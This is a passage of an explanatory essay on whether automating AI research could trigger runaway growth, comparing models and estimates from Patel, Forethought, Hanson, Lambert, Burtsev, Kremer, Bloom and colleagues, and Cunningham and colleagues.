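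This is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not replace researchers on open-ended questions, but weaker evidence about how much AI research depends on that ability. Patel thinks AI research depends on it less than mathematics does, since in mathematics new concepts matter more than long lists of solved problems. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they have made progress for a decade and a half without much new theory. He points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, when there was little evidence that it could ask deep questions of its own.

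Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that someone has to define what counts as better before AI can pursue it, and that defining it is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A method that works on one measure often works elsewhere. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

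This reply is strong for improvements to the learning method itself but less convincing for research taste. A researcher with a good measure can tell which of two finished experiments went better, but not which of a thousand to run first. An AI with unlimited computing power could run them all. If the supply is fixed, poor choices waste it, so the lack of checkable answers makes the shortage worse.

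### Whether AI can make its own data

In July, Transformer quoted Patel among the skeptics. He suspected that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. By November, he expected superintelligence by 2030. He had come to think that AI could automate AI research first, and that its remaining weaknesses would then disappear quickly.

A study that Patel funded supports his view of data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which models learn from text. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic data, which is made by computer. Patel argues that AI researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else, so an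 automated AI researcher could do it too.

But Forethought argues that filtering can only raise the average quality of data to that of the best people have produced, a limit it calls the human-quality ceiling. To go beyond it, AI has to create demonstrations better than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. That takes computing power and is harder than collecting what experts already know. If much of the measured progress in algorithms is really progress in data, forecasts based on it may be too optimistic about progress above the ceiling.

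In some areas, AI can get past the limit on training data by generating its own. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so AI can generate many mathematics problems and answers and train on those that pass a check. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level at chess within hours by playing against itself.

A second problem arises when AI invents new methods. Today's models understand the transformer because they learned from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code by people who use it. A technique that an AI invented last week would have none of these. Forethought calls the resources needed to make up for this the "paradigm tax". An AI that matches human researchers on existing methods could fall behind them on its own discoveries until it had produced enough examples to learn from.

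The tax would disappear if AI could learn from as few examples as people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed far more practice. Forethought expects automated researchers to find a learning method at least as efficient as people's, using only digital tasks. It argues that learning methods transfer well even though trained models often don't. For example, the method behind AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, though a model trained on chess can't play Go. With efficient learning, recordings of people at work would be enough. A thousand people in one job could record more than 300 years of experience in four months. Reed is skeptical because an AI trained on existing research might be especially bad at inventing a new approach to learning. McIntyre adds that recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods.

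Forethought mainly argues that these problems would slow an explosion down without stopping it from accelerating. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the time an explosion takes. Going beyond human-quality data makes each step harder by about the same amount, which lowers θ in the Jones equation and leaves λ and β unchanged. If every step takes 50 percent longer, doubling times of 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months become 18, 13, 9 and 6.4 months, and growth still runs away.

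This depends on the extra difficulty staying constant. In that example, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the last, so the delay from data would have to grow by more than 41 percent per doubling to stop the acceleration. But with β = 0.9, growth of just over 7 percent per doubling would be enough. Because r for AI software may be close to 1, even a slowly growing data problem could turn runaway growth into fading growth.

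Nobody has yet measured how this delay changes over several generations of AI-made data. Some evidence could come from fields where training data is already close to the best human work. If progress there has not slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, the effect of passing the ceiling is probably small. Patel notes that in mathematics and competitive programming, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. However, a computer can check the answers in those fields, so similar progress in choosing research questions would be much stronger evidence that AI can do without human data.

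## The view between them: a burst or a faster steady pace

Closing the research loop could lead to something between runaway growth and a fizzle. Growth could jump to a much faster rate and then hold steady, or it could speed up for a few months or years and then slow down. People who expect these outcomes think that AI systems doing the research would make a big difference, but that something else would soon limit progress.

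### Hanson: copyable workers and a faster economy

Robin Hanson based his view on the history of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divided the past two million years into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Farming sped growth up about 250-fold, and industry about 60-fold. Hanson wrote that after another jump of this size, the world economy would double in between a week and a month. His ratios give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

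He thought that only a replacement for human labour could cause such a jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, whereas even a huge improvement in one small industry adds little to the whole economy. By this reasoning, automating AI research would not be enough unless it led to machines that could do most other mental work too.

Hanson expected the first such machines to be whole-brain emulations, detailed computer copies of particular people's brains. But his argument applies to any machine that can do most mental tasks as well as people, even if machines never become more intelligent than people. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy only thousands. Copying a machine worker takes much less time than raising and educating a person, and he thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing also falls faster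 than the economy grows, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper. Faster growth would also bring more money for developing computers, which would improve faster still.

The effect on computer development is a feedback loop that could itself lead to runaway growth. But in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected the economy "to settle into a new faster growth rate", because people would find the easy improvements first. He guessed that engineers would quickly make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run, then find further gains hard. He allowed that even faster growth, or an ultimate limit, might follow within a few years.

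Hanson thought that tools which improve one another often go through a "storm" of rapid progress that usually runs out quickly. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of users as well as a few key insights. Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare a mouse to a self-improving AI.

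Yudkowsky also objected to predicting a doubling time without knowing what would cause it. He argued that a drug that added a few points to everyone's IQ and a superintelligence that rewrote its own code could hardly both make the economy double every month. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possibilities together, and that different inventions could well lead to different rates.

The historical evidence for steady eras is also disputed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the growth rate has been roughly proportional to population over the past million years. That describes one long acceleration, driven by the loop between population and technology. If Kremer is right, machines bought with economic output could restart that loop, and the same history would be evidence for runaway growth.

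### Lambert: self-improvement with losses

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is already improving AI but expects no dramatic jump. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he predicted a year or more of rapid progress that would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that a runaway needs a closed loop that produces bigger improvements each time and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

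He thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting unfamiliar text, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. He estimates that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Researchers have to make those last gains without making the model worse at something else. During his PhD, many people were excited about software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

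Lambert also expects each extra agent to add less than the one before. Agents built on similar models tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to direct the agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but only some people can use 30 or 40 well, and few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. In the Jones equation, this would mean a low λ. If λ were 0.3, ten times as many agents would only double the pace of research.

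Finally, people will still decide which projects get computing power. Lambert expects this to slow progress only slightly, but he doubts that any company will let agents run experiments on billions of dollars' worth of chips entirely by themselves.

Much of this friction exists because people are still in the loop, so it is better evidence about how soon the loop will close than about what a closed loop would do. Lambert does expect AI managers to have the same trouble finding useful work for hundreds of agents, but his main evidence is that human managers have it. His forecast is also hard to test, because he doesn't say which measure of progress would look linear. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by November, which fits the rapid year he predicted but would also fit the start of runaway growth.

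### How a burst could end

Cunningham and colleagues call temporary runaway growth a "growth spurt" and think one is likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if the process used no computing power, the other would still use 50 units, so overall efficiency could at most double. The feedback loop weakens as the process improves. At the start, a 1 percent improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by half a percent. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09 percent, because the process accounts for 5 of the remaining 55 units.

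Other processes have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels use a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, perfect ones could only double its output. If each round of work removes half of the remaining waste, efficiency rises from 50 percent to 75, 87.5 and then 94 percent, and output grows by 50, 17 and then 7 percent. The extra output can run more AI researchers, but growth continues only if they can improve something other than kernels.

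Many algorithms have much more room to improve than this, and some have already improved by factors of hundreds or thousands. But Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with kernels, and least with new model designs. A spurt might therefore begin where there is least room to improve.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) gives a more general reason for a burst to end. He compares how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research with how much harder that research becomes. The ratio of the two, which he calls the reproduction number, works like loop strength and has the same threshold of 1. In the closed-loop equation, this ratio stays at λ/β forever. Burtsev instead assumes that each research paradigm, or general approach to building AI, has a limit. In his equations, the rate at which research gets harder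 doubles every time the remaining distance to the limit halves. The reproduction number must therefore eventually fall below 1, unless the feedback can also grow without bound.

He illustrates this by placing artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80 percent of the way. Guided by expert surveys, he assumes AGI would take 24 years without feedback. The table shows what happens as he strengthens the feedback, with peak reproduction numbers calculated from his formula.

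| Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a peak of 0.2, improvements never amplify one another, much as Lambert expects, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner. With a peak of 1.1, improvements amplify one another only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit, well before AGI. This burst still leaves research far more productive, and the later stretch takes 12 years instead of 72. In the strongest case, the burst carries AI past both milestones and ends about 87 percent of the way to the limit.

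Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes and had no measurements of them, so these dates are not forecasts. His limit applies to only one paradigm. A new kind of model could move the limit further away and set off another burst, and if new paradigms came quickly enough, the result could look much like runaway growth.

### A simulation of the burst

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, tries to estimate the probabilities of these outcomes. The simulation begins when AI takes over all research at an AI company, with 30 AI systems replacing each researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Computing power stays fixed, and all further progress comes from better software (algorithms, data and ways of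 using models).

Software progress first jumps to several times its recent pace. After that, each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r is the return to research, and p does the job of λ: it is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles and computing power stays fixed. Unlike in the closed-loop equation, r falls by an equal amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do, so any acceleration eventually ends.

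Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more AI researchers (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed-up, they drew on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model. Most of these gave figures between 10 and 28, but they chose a lower median because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. For r, they began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. Five adjustments raised it to as much as 4, then lowered it to 1.2.

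The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. They then guessed how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency, for instance by learning from better data. A year of progress in the table means a tenfold rise in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

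At least three years of AI progress fitted into one year or less in 57 percent of runs, and into four months in 41 percent. At least ten years fitted into one year in 18 percent of runs, and into four months in 12 percent. Forethought assumes that recent progress came about equally from software and from more computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

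This can happen without runaway growth. With all four inputs at their medians, Forethought's equations give about four years of progress in the first year. A steady eightfold speed-up would also give four. Feedback shortens the doubling time by only about a quarter before falling returns lengthen it again, and the second year adds little more than one year of progress. The first year's progress therefore depends heavily on the size of the initial jump. If the jump were fourfold, the first year would bring only about two and a half years of progress.

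Davidson and Houlden chose the ranges behind these percentages largely by judgement, and they have little confidence in the exact figures. They assumed that returns fall steadily, but r might instead collapse early or hold up until software is close to its limit. They also assumed that extra thinking can partly make up for fixed computing power, and that nobody pauses for safety or legal checks. Progress would be faster if computing power grew.

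They tried two variations. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models barely changed the results. Introducing AI researchers gradually raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32 percent, largely because this version starts earlier, when returns are higher and the limit is further away. Erdil and Barnett are more skeptical and doubt that a software-driven explosion would get much beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

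### Why a few hundredfold could be enough

A 300-fold rise in effective compute would equal about two and a half years of progress at the pace Forethought assumes. For comparison, the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, came three years after ChatGPT. The burst would start from AI that already matched expert researchers, so even a modest advance could take it well beyond them.

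Such a burst would be hard to tell from a true runaway while it lasted. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an equation for singular growth can accurately describe a very large rise in capability even if growth later levels off. Anyone who had to respond during the rise would face much the same problem in both cases.

Faster progress also makes a short lead a bigger advantage. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company six months ahead of its rival has about a threefold advantage. If four years of progress happen in one, the same six-month lead gives it a hundredfold advantage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid progress could open large gaps in power between companies or countries and leave less time to develop safeguards against AI that pursues the wrong goals. Laws and job markets would also have less time to adjust.

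A burst would be easier to tell from a runaway once growth slowed. Rivals could then catch up and governments would have time to respond, whereas in a runaway the leader would keep pulling away. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where answers are easy to check, so a burst could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software while progress remained slow in fields where checking is harder.

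## Whether human research effort was really fixed

Proponents say past progress was steady because human researchers were a fixed input. That is true of each researcher's brain, but the number of researchers has grown enormously. Steady progress may therefore have depended on growing research effort.

### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results in computer chips, crop yields, medicine and individual firms, and in the US economy as a whole. They split growth into two factors:

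growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage growth that each researcher contributes. In every area studied, research effort was rising substantially and productivity was falling sharply. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this and related work, also finds that technological improvements in varied fields require more and more research.

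In absolute terms, each chip researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971. If density doubled every two years over that period, it rose about 3 million-fold. With 18 times as many researchers, each one added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per chip. Researchers became less productive only in the sense that each contributed a smaller percentage gain.

The extra researchers made a great difference. Jones assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. On that assumption, the Jones equation implies that if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years.

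So the proponents' premise is false if it means that total research effort stayed the same. A weaker version still holds, which is that research labour grew mostly for reasons outside the feedback loop and no faster than society could train people. The extra chip researchers came from a growing population, more years of schooling and larger budgets. Denser chips helped those researchers work and helped pay their salaries, but they didn't produce new engineers.

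### A past loop that ran through births

For most of history, better technology did produce more potential inventors, because it fed more people. Kremer (1993) modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* using two assumptions.

The first comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows until there is so little food per person that births only just replace deaths. Better farming raises that limit. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, income per person is proportional to

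A × p^(−1/3)

where A is technology and p is population. To keep income at the same level, population must rise with the cube of A, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and everyone can use them, since an invention takes the same work to make whether a thousand people use it or a million. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together, the two assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is also proportional to population, so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate.

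The table gives some of Kremer's figures. Each growth rate is the average from that date until his next estimate, and the last column gives the doubling time at that rate.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 210 |
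| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 |

Kremer also tested the alternative that technology sped itself up without needing more people, as better tools led to better tools. To match the population record, each doubling of technology would have had to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate came nowhere near rising eightfold. This supports the proponents' claim that tools improving tools is not enough for runaway growth when technology does not also increase the supply of researchers.

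Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. With Kremer's simplest assumptions, the model predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, whereas the estimate he used was 0.36.

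This is the closest historical example of a closed loop. Better technology led to more inventors without anyone having to decide to fund them, while human brains stayed much the same.

It also had an advantage that a loop of AI researchers may lack. Technology that was 1 percent better supported 3 percent more people, so the strength of the loop was three times the return to research, and growth could run away with a return of just over one-third. In the basic closed loop for AI, algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient allow 1 percent more AI researchers, so the return has to exceed 1 for growth to run away.

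Whether the population loop passed even its lower threshold depends on how we measure the return. Kremer assumed that technology had recently grown by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, which gives a return of 2 and a loop strength of 6. Jones puts the return at one-third for the modern United States, partly because he measures research effort, which has grown faster than population. That gives a loop strength of exactly 1, at which growth would be steady.

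### Doubts about the early data

Most of the population figures in Kremer's table are estimates rather than counts. Those before 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology, and most of them come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that the estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

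Changing one such estimate can reverse the result. In Kremer's data, population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. His appendix also reproduces estimates by the demographer John Durand, who put the population in AD 1 at about 300 million instead of 170 million. With Durand's figure, the two rates become 0.043 and 0.037 percent, so growth slows slightly instead of speeding up.

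Kremer checked his result against Durand's series and found that larger populations still grew faster. But that series covers only five periods, and three of them begin in 1500 or later, when everyone agrees that growth sped up.

Garfinkel found very little support for a long acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks the evidence fits a single jump from slow to fast growth at least as well. He also found that using more recent data to estimate one of the model's parameters may remove its prediction of runaway growth. He suspects the model exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before industrialization.

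One commenter on his essay accepted that the figures from AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but said that dropping them removes only one piece of evidence. Growth has sped up over several centuries since 1500, where the data is better, and a model with a few eras of constant growth fits that poorly. Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined the period from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found a mix of the two patterns. Population at first grew at a constant rate, doubling about every 1,440 years. Growth then gradually sped up and accelerated further around 1700.

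The safest conclusion is that growth accelerated for a few centuries before the 1960s, which is enough to show that it has not always been steady. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call constant exponential growth "a recent historical anomaly". But this acceleration supports Kremer's explanation less strongly, because trade, energy, medicine and scientific institutions also changed a great deal in those centuries.

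### Why the population loop ended

In 1960, the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended the population trend of the previous two thousand years in *Doomsday* and calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed that they were joking about the date. In February, the magazine Selecciones (2026) reported that the population had passed 8.3 billion, according to UN data.

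Kremer's model explains why the trend broke. As technology improved faster, population had to grow faster to keep income per person down, but people can only have and raise children so quickly. Eventually population growth could not keep up with technology, and incomes rose. In poor societies, higher incomes had led to more surviving children. Once people became richer, they had fewer children, because with more education and higher wages they gave up more income for the time they spent raising them. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then declined.

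The loop therefore ended when extra output stopped turning into extra people. There was no famine, inventors still had ideas, and both technology and output kept growing. Countries could still move a larger share of their workers into research, which is how US research effort grew faster than the labour force. That can't continue forever, since the share can't exceed 100 percent.

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggested that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers again. Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research, notes in an analysis that earlier slowdowns in growth each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but says no one can be sure that this one will.

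### The two readings of falling research productivity

Skeptics take Bloom and colleagues' findings as evidence against runaway growth. If AI researchers face the same rising difficulty, a much larger workforce might only maintain today's pace, which is close to Naam's argument.

Proponents use the same figures to work out how much progress the extra effort bought. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35 percent a year, if we compound it continuously. An 18-fold increase in effort over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 is about 7 percent a year. Dividing one by the other gives the return to research:

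r = 35 / 7 = 5

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of density therefore needed only about 14 percent more research than the one before.

When people do the research, someone has to supply the extra 14 percent of research labour. In a closed loop, where each doubling of chip technology also doubled the number of AI researchers, labour would grow by 100 percent, far more than the 14 percent needed. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months. After ten doublings, each researcher would contribute about a quarter as much percentage growth as at the start, but there would be 1,024 times as many researchers, so technology would grow about 270 times as fast.

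Growth can therefore run away even as research productivity falls, as long as the number of researchers rises faster than their productivity falls. With an r of one-third, as for the US economy, each doubling takes eight times as much research as the last. Doubling the workforce is then far from enough, and growth fades.

For predicting which of these would happen in a closed loop, how much harder research gets with each doubling is a better guide than the annual decline in research productivity. By Jones's rough accounts, productivity fell by about 7 percent a year in chips but only about 3 percent a year in the US economy. The decline was faster in chips because researchers there got through far more doublings each year, though each doubling made the next only slightly harder.

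The figure of 5 probably overstates what extra thinking alone could achieve. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their count of researchers includes spending on equipment and materials. Forethought estimates that if human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, the return to thinking alone is about 3, still well above the threshold of 1. Chip research also drew on advances in optics, chemistry and software made elsewhere, and if the measured effort leaves those out, the true return is lower again. The return for AI software needs to be estimated separately.

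### A thousandfold rise in a few years

At 7 percent a year, research effort takes about a century to rise a thousandfold. AI could add that much labour within a few years, and there is no historical record of what happens when a field gains so many researchers so quickly.

Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, so very different values can produce the same history. For example, r is about 5 if λ is 1 (extra researchers don't get in one another's way) and β is about 0.19, but also if λ is 0.3 (crowding is severe) and β is about 0.06. With either pair of values, chip density would keep doubling every two years while research effort grew by 7 percent a year. But if labour suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would at first be a thousand times as fast with a λ of 1 and only eight times as fast with a λ of 0.3. Crowding would also make any acceleration in a closed loop more gradual.

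Even these calculations assume that λ stays the same. When a workforce grows gradually, new people can specialise and build on what their colleagues finished last year. If a thousand times as many researchers arrived at once, they would all start from the same published results, and many might try the same ideas. AI researchers might coordinate much better than people do, but we can't learn that from the chip industry's history either.

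The other inputs also grew in the past. Chip companies that hired more engineers bought more equipment for them and built more test chips. In Kremer's population loop, each additional person could farm, make tools and try things out as well as think. Automating research alone would multiply only the thinking. Trammell and Korinek find that in economic models, growth accelerates dramatically if machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines, but may not if they automate only research. Kremer's loop resembles the first case more closely, because the additional people also did production work.

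## Whether returns to AI research are high enough

Calculating r for AI software by the method that gave about 5 for chips requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and of the effort behind it. Both are hard to measure, and r seems close enough to 1 that a modest error in either could put the estimate on the wrong side of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from 2024 estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and later ones by Forethought, that a fixed team of people would not produce runaway growth in AI software. Whether growth runs away therefore depends on how much research labour the AI itself adds.

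### How fast AI software improves

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects measurements of how quickly AI software has become more efficient. Most of them track the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

| Task | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Running image recognition, 2012–2017 | 15 months |
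| Training image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play Dota, a video game | 25 days |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 10 to 18 months |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

Algorithms outside AI have a more mixed record. In one analysis, close to half of algorithm families barely improved on large datasets over several decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency.

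Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models, because the first automated researchers will probably be built on them. They thought 8 months was too slow, because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and a single one can help as much as increasing computing power more than fivefold. They thought 3.6 months was too fast, because it is based on prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. They settled on about 6 months, compared this with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster, which would put r above 1.

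Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, or doubled every 8 to 12 months. If efficiency doubles every 6 months, r is between 1.3 and 2. But the range for the doubling time of efficiency in training language models is 5 to 14 months, which alone widens the range of r to about 0.5 to 2.4. Forethought's simulation of a software explosion used an even wider range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6.

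These figures probably miss some of the progress, because efficiency measures compare systems that do the same thing and so capture little of the value of new abilities. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation and giving it a simple interface. That made the model far more useful, but the gain is hard to express as a saving in computing power. Forethought thinks new abilities may have contributed more than efficiency, in which case the true r is higher.

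### Counting computing power as an input

Researchers at AI companies also use far more computing power than they used to. If the extra computing power produced part of the progress, dividing all of the progress by the growth in staff overstates the staff's contribution.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in two ways for the research group Epoch AI. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimate of r was above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and was highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large, with estimates on both sides of 1. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work on computer vision.

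Their other estimate used people and computing power at OpenAI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models tripled. As continuously compounded rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing power took two-thirds of research spending and people one-third, and weighted the two growth rates accordingly:

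r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Staff growth alone would have given an r of 1.3, so counting computing power brings it from above the threshold to just below.

The bigger change comes when AI takes over the thinking and the stock of chips stays fixed. Extra AI researchers then add only to the labour part of research effort. If labour counts for a third of that effort, 1 percent more of it raises the total by a third of a percent, and the loop strength is a third of r, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill found that the same threefold cut would put all their central estimates below 1, including those based on paper counts.

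The loop strength stays below 1 across the estimated range for computing power's share of spending. It is 0.4 if the share is 59 percent and 0.23 if the share is 75 percent. For the loop to reach 1 under the central estimates, efficiency would have to grow about thirtyfold a year instead of threefold.

Other errors could have made this result too low. OpenAI has drawn on ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. If total effort, including the universities', grew only half as fast as OpenAI's, r would double to 1.9 and the loop strength to 0.64, which is still below 1.

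The threefold cut depends on labour always counting for a third, however much of it there is. Extra labour might replace chips more or less easily than that implies, and the data Whitfill and Wu collected from four AI companies did not settle which.

These estimates, like the basic closed-loop equation, include the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that including intelligence could make the loop much stronger than estimated, or weaker if intelligence grows more slowly than efficiency.

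### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and eight co-authors brought the quality of AI into the calculation in September 2026. They measured it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that merges the scores of many benchmarks. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Growth runs away if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

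The return to research is r again, but research effort now includes people, AI researchers and the computing power used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues combine these by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending, because a company trying to get the most from its budget will move money towards whichever input adds more, until each input's share of spending matches its contribution. They don't know the exact shares, but this hardly matters while the main inputs grow at similar rates. They assume that staff and computing power both roughly triple each year. A 2024 estimate found that efficiency also triples each year, so r is about 1.

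To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use Epoch's data on how ECI scores rise with training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute. Each doubling then adds about 4.5 ECI points, and each tenfold gain about 15. In their formula, this is an elasticity of 6.5. The number looks large because they define capability as e raised to the ECI score, so a single point nearly triples it. A different definition would change this elasticity but would change the middle number in the opposite direction, leaving the product the same.

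The middle number is the one nobody has measured properly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore worked out how large it has to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra ECI point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. With an r of 1, research effort must also rise by 15 percent to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The loop can sustain itself if the extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. For example, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have needed to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

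To see how close AI companies are to this, the paper starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the report that accompanied another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 percent a point, or 8.7 percent with continuous compounding. The implied loop strength is

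1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

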